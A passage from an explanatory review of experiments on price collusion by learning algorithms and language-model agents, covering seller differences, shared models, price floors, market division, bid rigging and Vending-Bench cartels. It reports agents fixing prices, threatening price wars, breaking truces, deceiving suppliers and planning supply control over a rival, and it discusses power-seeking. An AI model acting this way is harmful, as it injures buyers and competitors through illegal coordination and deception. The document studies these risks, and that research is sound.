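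The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that published research and antitrust cases influence the agents, in which case writing about collusion could make it more common. Their own paper first circulated in January 2024, too late to be in the training data of the version of GPT-4 they used, but it may be in GPT-5.2's.

The test markets are also small and stable. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out many real complications and that they studied only one length of time. None of their variations added a new competitor, the change that most weakened collusion among Q-learning agents. When Garra added a third seller that charged random prices close to 1.47, the DeepSeek agents ended below the competitive price for that market in all 14 runs. Data from real shops cannot yet make up for these limits. *On the Fragility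 of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that firms have not used language models for pricing long enough to produce public data on a large scale.

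## How the mix of models, data and instructions changes the outcome

In most of these experiments, every seller uses the same language model and sees the same data. Real competitors buy software from different vendors, pursue different goals and know different amounts about each other. If high prices depend on sellers being alike, such prices may be much rarer in practice than in simulations. Experiments from 2026 suggest that some differences between sellers make high prices less likely, but others do not.

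### Unequal patience and unequal data

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan used the standard two-seller market and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each agent's prompt stated a discount factor of 0.95 if the agent was meant to be patient, or 0 if it was meant to care only about the current round. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The averages come from ten runs per pairing.

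| Pair | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |

Fish and colleagues had asked their agents only in general terms to prefer early profit, and prices hardly changed. With an explicit discount factor of 0, prices fell to the competitive level.

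Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of unequal patience with the standard theory of repeated games, in which collusion requires every seller's discount factor to be high enough. A patient agent cannot deter a rival that ignores the future, so one impatient seller is enough to end collusion.

Strictly, this argument predicts a price of 1.47, not 1.62. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The impatient agent's best reply to 1.65 in a single round was about 1.55, but that would have earned it only about 1 per cent more. The patient agent could have raised its profit for the round by about 5 per cent by charging 1.53. A mixed pair can therefore stay above the competitive price because the patient agent keeps its price high and the impatient one gains little by going much lower.

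For unequal data, the model adds the probability $m$ that a rival notices a price cut. A seller does better to keep to the monopoly price if

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{(\pi^D - \pi^M) + m\,(\pi^M - \pi^N)}$$

where $\pi^D$ is again the profit from undercutting. With the profits of the standard market, a discount factor of 0.39 is enough if the rival notices every cut. The threshold rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half of them and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. A seller with a poorly informed rival has more reason to cheat.

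This explains the direction of the result but probably not its size. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.95, at which the threat should work even if the rival notices only 4 per cent of cuts. The agent that could not see its rival's prices could still see its own sales, which drop when the rival undercuts it.

The run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail suggests a simpler reason. The agent without rival data chose 1.60 early and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. The problem seems to have been that the agents never agreed on a higher price, not that one of them cheated.

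Repeating the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, gave much higher prices. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average was 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal data. Keppo and colleagues count this as confirmation, because differences between the agents again lowered prices. But average prices stayed above the monopoly price, and moving closer to it would have raised profits. If both sellers had charged the average price, the profit gain would have been 0.14 for the matched pair, 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal data.

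### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also added more patient copies of the DeepSeek agent. They measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and reported rises of 36, 11 and 3 per cent with three, four and five sellers. Extra sellers lower the competitive price, however, and the market's demand formula gives larger rises:

| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise above the competitive price |
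|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price, perhaps partly because it was a round number. Four agents took 542 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion failed to emerge among five agents, because the agents never met the test of keeping their prices within 5 per cent of each other. But the lowest price in the final round averaged 1.51, which was still 15 per cent above the competitive level, so the agents were not competing fully even though they failed to settle on a common price.

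### Different models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which models they used. Lee chose the cheapest versions of Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI) and DeepSeek, and set reasoning to the minimum. Every agent received the same prompt, a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' profitability text, and saw everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds.

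There were 11 combinations: four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, and one of each. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. This table shows the average profit gain over the last 50 rounds, with markets of four identical models on the diagonal:

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
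| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

With one of each model, the profit gain was 0.02.

Claude and Gemini kept prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2. GPT's figure is negative because its agents priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so many buyers left that the sellers earned less than competitive firms would. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the agents also priced too high, keeping their opening price of 3.00, which they described as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

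Mixing models did not clearly lower profits overall. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Profit gains were higher when Gemini was combined with Claude or DeepSeek than the average of the two models' single-model markets, and lower when Claude was combined with DeepSeek. Lee cautions that none of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

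Lee traces the pattern to the first 30 rounds. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell as the agents responded to each other's cuts, but after about 30 rounds Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. From then on, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude 18 per cent. Markets that include Gemini start at a higher price and tend to settle at a higher one.

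This fits poorly with the idea that a threat of retaliation holds prices up. The agents that kept prices highest were among the least likely to respond to a price cut, and they earned less as a result. When two Gemini sellers met two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small discount gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Economists know this pattern from markets with a price leader, which keeps the price up while its followers sell more by charging slightly less.

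One might expect owners to drop a model that its rivals exploit. The figures for Gemini and DeepSeek suggest otherwise:

| Two sellers use | Other two use Gemini | Other two use DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.24 |

When their rivals use DeepSeek, two sellers earn more by using Gemini than by using DeepSeek themselves, although the rivals earn even more. An owner who looked at its own profit would therefore have reason to keep Gemini, but one who compared its profit with its rivals' might not. The experiment always switched two sellers together, so it does not show what one owner would gain by switching alone.

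Keppo and colleagues tested a milder difference between models by pairing their 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter one. The average price barely changed, at 1.78, but the pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. They call the larger model the leader because it found a stable price first. In the run they show, however, the larger model ended at about 1.75 and the smaller one at about 1.80, so the larger model had the lower price and earned more.

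Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### The same model, connected differently

Sellers that use the same model can still connect it to the market in different ways. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash to two sellers of identical products. The cheaper seller gets all the buyers. Each unit costs 0.10, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and the competitive price is at most 0.126.

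In one arrangement, the model set a price every round after receiving the full history, including the rival's prices. In the other, it ran only every 25 or 50 rounds, when it received a summary of its own results and assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices. A program then drew the actual prices using those probabilities.

Buyers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the first arrangement and 95 per cent when both used the second. The instructions cannot explain the whole difference, because the version that intervened every 50 rounds had the same profit-focused instructions as the first arrangement.

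To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the logit market. Asking the model for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level, but changing the information it received lowered them. Under the full second arrangement, the price was no more than 13 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed the arrangements, prices did not simply fall in between. In one run, an agent with the full history faced one that read summaries and assigned probabilities, but did so every round and could also see its rival's prices. In the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged the maximum of 0.36. The second matched it two thirds of the time, priced one step lower the rest of the time, and earned 66 per cent of the profit. The researchers call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

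When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, the market price fell to about 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level. That agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it earned 71 per cent of the profit. But in two markets that each had one agent with the full history and two that read summaries, the price ended close to the competitive level.

Each of these mixed markets had only one run, so the figures show what can happen rather than what usually does. Which agent earns the larger share of the profit can also change with the model. In a related pairing of an agent given a summary with one given the full history, the agent with the summary took 86 per cent of the profit when both sellers used Gemini, but the agent with the full history took 96 per cent when both used GPT-5.6 Terra with a medium level of reasoning.

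### One model that learns from both sellers

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, mathematically analyze the opposite case, in which competitors use the same model and its provider retrains it on their results. In each round, the model recommends either a high or a low price to each of two sellers, who always follow the advice. The payoffs are the same as in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, with the high price in place of investing. The examples that follow again set the game's factor, $r$, at 1.8.

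Two numbers describe the model. Its propensity, $\theta$, is the strength of its internal preference for the high price, from 0 to 1. Its output fidelity, $f$, is the probability that its output matches that preference, from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (a perfect match). Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, raises output fidelity. Owners have ordinary reasons to do this, such as wanting the same answer each time they ask the same question.

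When the provider retrains the model, it compares what the two recommendations have earned. The propensity rises if the high price has earned more and falls if it has earned less.

A simplified version shows why output fidelity matters. Suppose that in each round the model leans towards the high price with probability $\theta$ = 0.5, and that each seller's recommendation independently matches this leaning with probability $f$. The provider would then see these average profits:

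| Output fidelity | After a high recommendation | After a low recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 | 3.28 | 2.32 |

At 0.9, both sellers usually receive the same advice, so when one charges the high price, the other usually does too. The high price therefore looks better in the data, although either seller would have earned more by undercutting the other. Hansen and colleagues' agents were misled in the same way when their price tests coincided, but here the prices coincide because the sellers share a model.

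In this simplified version, the high price can come out ahead only if

$$f > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{2-r}{r}}\right)$$

which is two thirds when $r$ = 1.8. Cao and Hu prove that their model has a threshold of this kind. Below it, retraining always leads to low prices in the end. Above it, both low and high prices are stable, and the model's initial preference determines which of them emerges. With perfect output fidelity, any starting preference strictly between 0 and 1 leads to full collusion.

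The starting preference can be weak. In the simplified version with an output fidelity of 0.9, a propensity above about 2 per cent is enough for retraining to continue until the model recommends the high price about 89 per cent of the time. The occasional low prices would make the pattern harder to recognise as collusion.

Retraining less often makes the outcome more predictable, because each batch of results is larger, which averages out more of the luck. Cao and Hu show that if a model starts on the collusive side of the threshold, the probability of collusion approaches 1 as the batches grow.

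Lee's experiment offers some support for the first half of this argument. Each company's default temperature was 1, which allows plenty of randomness, yet every copy of Gemini chose the same opening price, as did every copy of Claude. The copies of GPT and DeepSeek did not, so sharing a model does not guarantee the same advice.

The second half is more speculative. Cao and Hu point out that several providers use customers' conversations for training by default. But to shift a model's preference, a provider would also have to learn what profits the model's pricing advice produced, and retrain the model often enough with those profits as the reward.

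### Instructions that improve themselves

Two sellers can also share instructions that a language model repeatedly revises. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents trade for 30 rounds in each of four markets. A language model then read the agents' records and rewrote a page of general advice, which both agents received in the next set of runs. Tian repeated this three times. The rewriting rules prohibited specific prices and secret signals between the agents.

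Prices were above the competitive level even without the advice. The revisions made prices steadier and the split of profit more even. Total profit did not change significantly, but after the third revision each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly level than at the start (p = 0.03). The agents also priced steadily in four markets that were not used in the revisions.

The advice tells a seller to think about its price relative to its competitor's, keep a steady discount or premium, and raise its price when the competitor does. It also says to avoid exact ties and to stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results. It never mentions cooperation, but Tian interprets it as tacit coordination. Following a rival's price increases plausibly helps keep prices high, but the final version also recommends charging less than the competition, which two sellers cannot both do.

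How far this was uninstructed depends on what counts as an instruction. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model to collude, and each agent's only instruction in the base prompt was to maximise its own user's profit. But some of the coordination came from the set-up, because both sellers followed the same advice, written by a model that had seen both sellers' private records.

Tian also says the revisions aim to maximise aggregate profit. If that means the two sellers' combined profit, it is a monopolist's goal. The arrangement resembles two competitors hiring the same consultant, so the results are weak evidence about sellers who refine their instructions separately. A better test would give each seller its own advice, based only on its own results.

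### Where the results seem to conflict

These studies cover different conditions:

| Study | Sellers | Rounds | Market | Main differences between sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | 2 to 5 | Up to 1,000 | Logit | Patience, data, model size, type of algorithm |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | 4 | 200 | Logit | Company that made the model |
| Bichler and colleagues, mixed markets | 2 to 4 | 300 | Cheapest seller gets all buyers | What the model sees and how it answers |
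| Cao and Hu | 2 | Long run, in theory | Two possible prices | None |
| Tian | 2 | 30 | Logit, with changing sensitivity to price | None |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, while Lee finds that mixing models does not reduce it in general. They mostly varied different factors. The differences that lowered prices in the first study were in the agents' goals and the information available to them, and Lee kept both the same for all agents. The two studies largely agree on the effect of differences between language models alone.

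Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent seems to contradict this. Keppo and colleagues first trained Q-learning agents against each other and then matched them with the DeepSeek agent. In the final round, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. They infer that different kinds of algorithm cannot interpret each other's signals. But Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents also competed much harder when they met an unfamiliar Q-learning agent, so the cause may be an unfamiliar partner rather than a different kind of algorithm.

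A run by Bichler and colleagues shows that very different programs can reach high prices together. It paired a language-model agent with a rival that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent charged exactly the same price as the rival. Since a tie splits the buyers, the rival made a sale every time and kept raising its price. Both reached the maximum price in round 21 and stayed there.

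The studies also disagree about how the number of sellers affects prices. Prices fell in Keppo and colleagues' experiment when a fourth DeepSeek agent joined, but four copies of Claude captured most of the monopoly profit in Lee's, and four full-history Gemini agents charged the maximum in a run by Bichler and colleagues. The number of sellers at which high prices break down therefore seems to depend on the model. How each study ends its runs may also affect the results. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once prices had settled, but Lee decided against this because a pilot had shown that it would miss later price changes, more so for some models than for others.

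Lee's market with one of each model comes closest to the situation described in the argument from seller differences. The average price was 1.41, against a competitive price of 1.33, and half of the 20 runs ended with profits near the competitive level. In three of the other ten runs, the four models, each from a different company, still captured at least 60 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make.

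## Other ways to restrict competition that agents found unprompted

Lee's agents, like most of the others so far, could affect competition only through the prices they set. Members of human cartels also agree on minimum prices, divide up products or customers, or take turns winning contracts, and firms that buy from the same seller sometimes hold down their bids. In experiments, software agents have now done or proposed all of these, mostly with no instruction except to make money. It is hard to say how much of this was the agents' own idea, since some experimenters gave them a way to talk and many of the agents had learned about cartels from their training texts.

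### Agreeing on a price floor

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. In one version, they also had a private message channel. In the first round, one agent used it to warn that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and to offer to coordinate who would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

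When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone would not prove it. Sellers of similar products with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard, but that price is close to cost. Anthropic does not say how high its agents' prices were. The price floors that agents agreed on are much clearer evidence of collusion.

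Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they compete little to begin with. This is probably not the full explanation, since mixing models from different companies did not clearly lower profits in Lee's markets.

Lech Mazur's bidding simulation, described in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, also let sellers exchange messages. An analyst scored the illegality of the agents' conduct in each game, up to a maximum of 10. In one game that scored 10, DeepSeek-R1 proposed that nobody ask for less than $70 "to protect profits". In another, it proposed a minimum of $110 for the first round and asked the others to confirm it. OpenAI's o4-mini suggested that every seller ask $102 to raise the market price. The analyst also credited it with a plan for rotation, in which firms take turns making the sale so that each gets a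 share without having to undercut the others.

These messages are clearer evidence of intent than of harm, because whether any of the proposals raised prices depends on whether the other sellers kept to them. DeepSeek-R1 also proposed a $66 price floor when the cost was $65, which is an attempt to fix prices even though it would protect a margin of only $1.

### Dividing up the products

Firms can avoid each other altogether if each keeps to its own product. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two language-model agents two products, A and B, and let them decide how much of each to make. This is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. For each product the price is

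$$p = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

where $Q$ is the number of units that the two firms make together. In the main version, a unit of A costs firm 1 40 and firm 2 50, and the costs of B are the other way round. The formula gives these results for product A, with B as the mirror image:

| | Competition | Complete division |
|---|---|---|
| Units of A from firm 1 | 46.7 | 60 |
| Units of A from firm 2 | 26.7 | 0 |
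| Price of A | 63.3 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit from both products | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' surplus, relative to competition | 1 | 0.67 |

Dividing the market raises each firm's profit by 25 per cent and reduces buyers' surplus by a third. This surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

Each firm still has a reason to cheat. If firm 1 has left product B to its rival, it can return to that market with 20 units and earn an extra 200 in that round. As with the price cut in the standard pricing market, cheating is unprofitable for a patient enough firm if it leads to permanent competition. Here, the firm's discount factor must be above 0.36.

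Lin and colleagues tested six models in runs of 50 rounds, pairing each model with a copy of itself. The agents could not communicate, but they saw the results of the last 15 rounds and kept files of plans and insights, as Fish and colleagues' agents did. In one run with GPT-4.1, each agent became the only maker of one product, and buyers' surplus fell to 73% of its competitive level. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that its competitor had essentially left product B, where the price had reached the monopoly price of $70. It also wrote a reminder to watch for sudden retaliation in product A.

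Some of this specialisation is harmless, because each firm makes one product more cheaply than the other firm does and would supply 64 per cent of it even under competition. But Lin and colleagues also show a run with costs of 49 and 50, where the agents still divided the products even though specialising saved almost nothing.

Dividing the products also hurts buyers only if the remaining producer of each product restricts output. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers. In one run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent recorded that its rival had abandoned product A and was making 85 units of B. A sole producer of 85 units would get a price of 57.5, lower than the price under competition.

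According to Lin and colleagues, agents never returned to a market they had left, which suggests they understood that returning would provoke retaliation. The GPT-4.1 agent's reminder fits that reading. But another GPT-4.1 agent explained its exit more simply, saying that total supply had pushed the price below cost, and a Claude agent even considered going back in its notes. Nobody forced an agent to re-enter, so the experiment does not show how the other agent would have responded.

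The pattern recurred when Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with six pairings of models, including some from different companies. They classed half of the 90 runs without a rule against collusion as severe collusion.

### Bidding low without a word

Banchio and Skrzypacz found in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) that whether Q-learning agents learn to bid low depends on what the winner pays. Their two agents both value an item at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, with ties decided by a coin toss. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction. Agents that competed fully would bid about 0.95 in both. The Q-learners have no memory of earlier auctions, so they cannot punish each other.

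Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. The seller earned 0.95 per auction on average under the second-price rule and 0.24 under the first-price rule. When both agents bid 0.24, each earns 0.38 per auction on average, about 15 times as much as when both bid 0.95.

The agents competed in second-price auctions and bid low in first-price ones, which the theory of repeated games would not predict. If bidders punish deviation by competing forever after, they need a discount factor of about one half to keep bids low under either rule. If they take turns winning, second-price auctions are much easier to rig, because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only its rival's low bid, while a rival that outbid it would have to pay 0.95.

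Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to how the agents search. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other now wins nothing, so it tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, but its estimate for 0.30 still reflects the period when both bid 0.30 and earned more, so both eventually return to 0.30. Outdated estimates also caused the cycles in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game.

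In a second-price auction, an agent that outbids a rival's 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It therefore has no reason to keep its bid close to its rival's, and the rival has to raise its own bid to that level to compete. Over time, both agents end up bidding at the top of the bid range.

The low bids disappeared when the auctioneer told the agents the lowest bid that would have won. Each agent could then calculate what all 19 bids would have earned. An agent bidding 0.35 could calculate that 0.30 would now lose, so it had no reason to return to 0.30. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with a memory might use the same information to collude.

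Later work suggests that low bidding occurs only with certain learning rules in certain auctions. The original agents started with an estimate of 100 for every bid, more than any bid could earn, and *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that the low bids depend on these starting values. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the payment rule made almost no difference on average to what Q-learners paid, and the number of bidders had the largest effect. Second-price auctions earned more than first-price auctions when the bidders used two kinds of bandit algorithm, but less when they used programs that pace their spending.

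### Exploiting the shopper's agent

Firms that don't compete with each other can also harm buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which online platforms and the sellers on them separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents. These strategies complement each other, leaving consumers worse off without any agreement between platforms and sellers.

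Suppose a shopping agent tends to choose products that appear first and have enthusiastic descriptions. A platform that earns a commission learns to put expensive products first, and a seller learns to write enthusiastic descriptions and charge more. Each strategy makes the other more profitable, even if neither firm knows what the other is doing. The two firms were never competitors, but together they weaken the pressure that a careful shopper would have put on prices.

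### Cartels among vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests whether language models can run a small business. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), one agent runs a simulated vending machine, orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. In *Vending-Bench 2*, also from Andon Labs, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, and customers almost always choose the cheapest product.

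Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels with the later Claude Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices and divided up markets. In one case it agreed to coordinate and then raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also often threatened other agents with a price war if they broke from the agreed prices. In one message, it asked a competitor to restore its prices and promised to hold its own in return. Researchers could therefore read its reward-punishment scheme in its messages instead of inferring it from prices, as they must with a Q-learner.

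In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Only Fable 5 proposed cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Despite its cartels, Fable 5 finished behind both competitors. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

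An agent can also propose collusion and then undercut the agents that agree to it. In a later game, every agent was buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to charge at least $2.15. As soon as they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). When customers look for the cheapest drink, a one-cent difference is enough to take most of the sales. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Collusion may do buyers little harm when agents break their agreements this often.

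By contrast, the newest report, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), found no collusion among these three models, although all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of their four Arena games. Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped forming cartels, but they show that a model can do well in this market without joining one.

### How unprompted it was

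None of these experimenters told an agent to collude, but they gave their agents very different starting points. The table adds Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents for comparison.

| Experiment | Goal given | Channel between rivals | Earlier knowledge of economics | Mention of illegality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Discounted profit | None | None | Impossible |
| Banchio and Skrzypacz | Discounted profit | None | None | Impossible |
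| Lin and colleagues | Long-run profit | None | From training texts | None in the published notes |
| Anthropic | Own profit | Private messages, or only a public listings board | From training texts | None in the published message |
| Mazur | Trading profit | Messages | From training texts | By the analyst; none in the messages quoted here |
| Andon Labs | Highest bank balance | Email | From training texts | Yes, by several models |

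Lin and colleagues gave the strongest hint. They told agents in the prompt that producing very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if it raised profit. To divide the market, the two agents then only had to drop different products, though they had to work this out without communicating.

A messaging channel can also act as a hint, because an agent that can message its competitors may reasonably conclude that its owner wants it to do so. Opus 4.8 reasoned similarly when it wrote that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". Experiments without a channel are better evidence that agents restrict competition on their own initiative, but they are harder to interpret because researchers have to infer coordination from prices and quantities.

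The agents' prior knowledge matters more than either. A Q-learner that responds to a rival's price cuts by cutting its own price learned to do so by trial and error, although its designer helped by letting it see the rival's last price.

A language model can draw on its training data. Anthropic's agent warned against a price war in the first round, before it had any market results to learn from. Lin and colleagues chose a market with two products partly because few published texts cover it, which makes a memorised answer less likely. But "specialise in what you make cheaply" and "avoid a fight you can't win" are common business advice, and following both comes close to dividing a market.

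The language-model experiments are weak evidence that agents can invent ways to restrict competition, but better evidence that they will use known ones when profit is the goal. The difference hardly matters to a buyer, but it matters for predicting what agents will do in situations that no text describes. Q-learners are more informative about those situations, although they are far less capable.

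The same training texts also teach a model that price-fixing is illegal. Fable 5 rejected it in one run as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in that run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

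The agents' awareness of the simulation might explain why they colluded. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 often wrote that they were in one, and an agent that believes its customers are imaginary may treat a cartel as a move in a game. But Fable 5, which would lie and collude, refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it do so. If it had simply thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had little reason to refuse. Andon Labs suggests, in what it calls speculation, that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the conduct and not on how much harm it would do.

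Models also gave different reasons for declining to collude. Opus 4.8 once declined because colluding was "probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that declines only to avoid a penalty might collude where it expects none. But as with Fish and colleagues' agents, the reasons a model writes down may not be what determines its choice.

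The experiments show that a plain profit goal can be enough to make agents restrict competition, but not that it usually is. The outcome ranged from severe collusion in half of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' runs to no collusion in Andon Labs' September games, depending on the model, the prompt and the market.

### Whether this is power-seeking

Some AI-safety researchers expect capable agents to seek power because resources and influence help with almost any goal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite two sources for this idea. Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless something counteracts this. Turner and colleagues found in 2021 that optimal strategies tend to gain and preserve control over resources and options. Petersson had a related reason for building a business test: in many hypothetical scenarios where an AI system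 becomes dangerous, it would need to acquire capital.

At first glance, cartels fit this theory well. Sellers with market power can set terms that competition would prevent. Agents as different as a table of 19 numbers and a large language model gained some of that power when their only goal was profit, which suggests that the pressure to seek it comes from the goal and the situation more than from any one design. A ban does not remove the pressure either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a written prohibition to the prompt and found no reliable improvement.

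Andon Labs also saw conduct that comes closer to seeking power than price-fixing does. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could control the competitor's supplies and dictate its prices. According to Andon Labs, some earlier Claude models had used their control of supplies in the same way. This kind of control lasts as long as the competitor has no other supplier, whereas a price agreement ends when one side breaks it.

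But the theory is about things that are useful for many different goals, and all of these agents had the same goal. High prices are also a very direct way to increase profit. An agent that raises its price after being told to maximise profit has done what its owner asked, in a way the owner may not have wanted. Its behaviour provides little evidence about what an agent with another goal would do.

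The Q-learners fit the theory less well than they first seem to. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents bid low because some of their estimates were out of date, and they stopped doing so when the auctioneer gave them one more piece of information. Some of Dou and colleagues' trading agents restricted competition because bad luck had led them to avoid large trades. A tendency to seek power should not disappear when an agent learns more about its options, and it would be strange for it to make agents trade less boldly.

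Collusion also requires restraint. An agent that divides a market leaves half of it to a rival, and one that keeps to a price floor gives up sales. An agent that wanted control for its own sake might try to drive its rivals out of business. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent betrayal is closer to that, but it is equally consistent with only wanting to sell more drinks.

The differences between language models are also evidence against a general tendency. In the same market and with the same goal, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 joined them and GPT-5.5 refused. If a profit goal alone produced the behaviour in any capable agent, GPT-5.5 should have shown it too, especially since it finished ahead of Fable 5. Training seems to make a large difference. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that Omohundro's claim applies only where nothing counteracts the tendency, but this makes the theory harder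 to test with experiments like these.

The price and auction experiments therefore provide little evidence that agents generally tend to seek power. Fable 5's plan to make a competitor dependent provides somewhat more, because it aimed at lasting control over another agent, but it also served a profit goal. A better test would be to give agents goals unrelated to profit, such as delivering as many meals as possible on a fixed budget, and see whether they still try to gain control over suppliers and rivals.

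## Evidence from real markets

Researchers who study real markets usually cannot calculate the competitive price, and often they cannot tell which sellers use pricing software. The most detailed field study found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose by more than a third where two local competitors both seemed to have adopted such software. This is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it does not show what the programs did or whether they learned to do it.

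### Why field evidence is scarce

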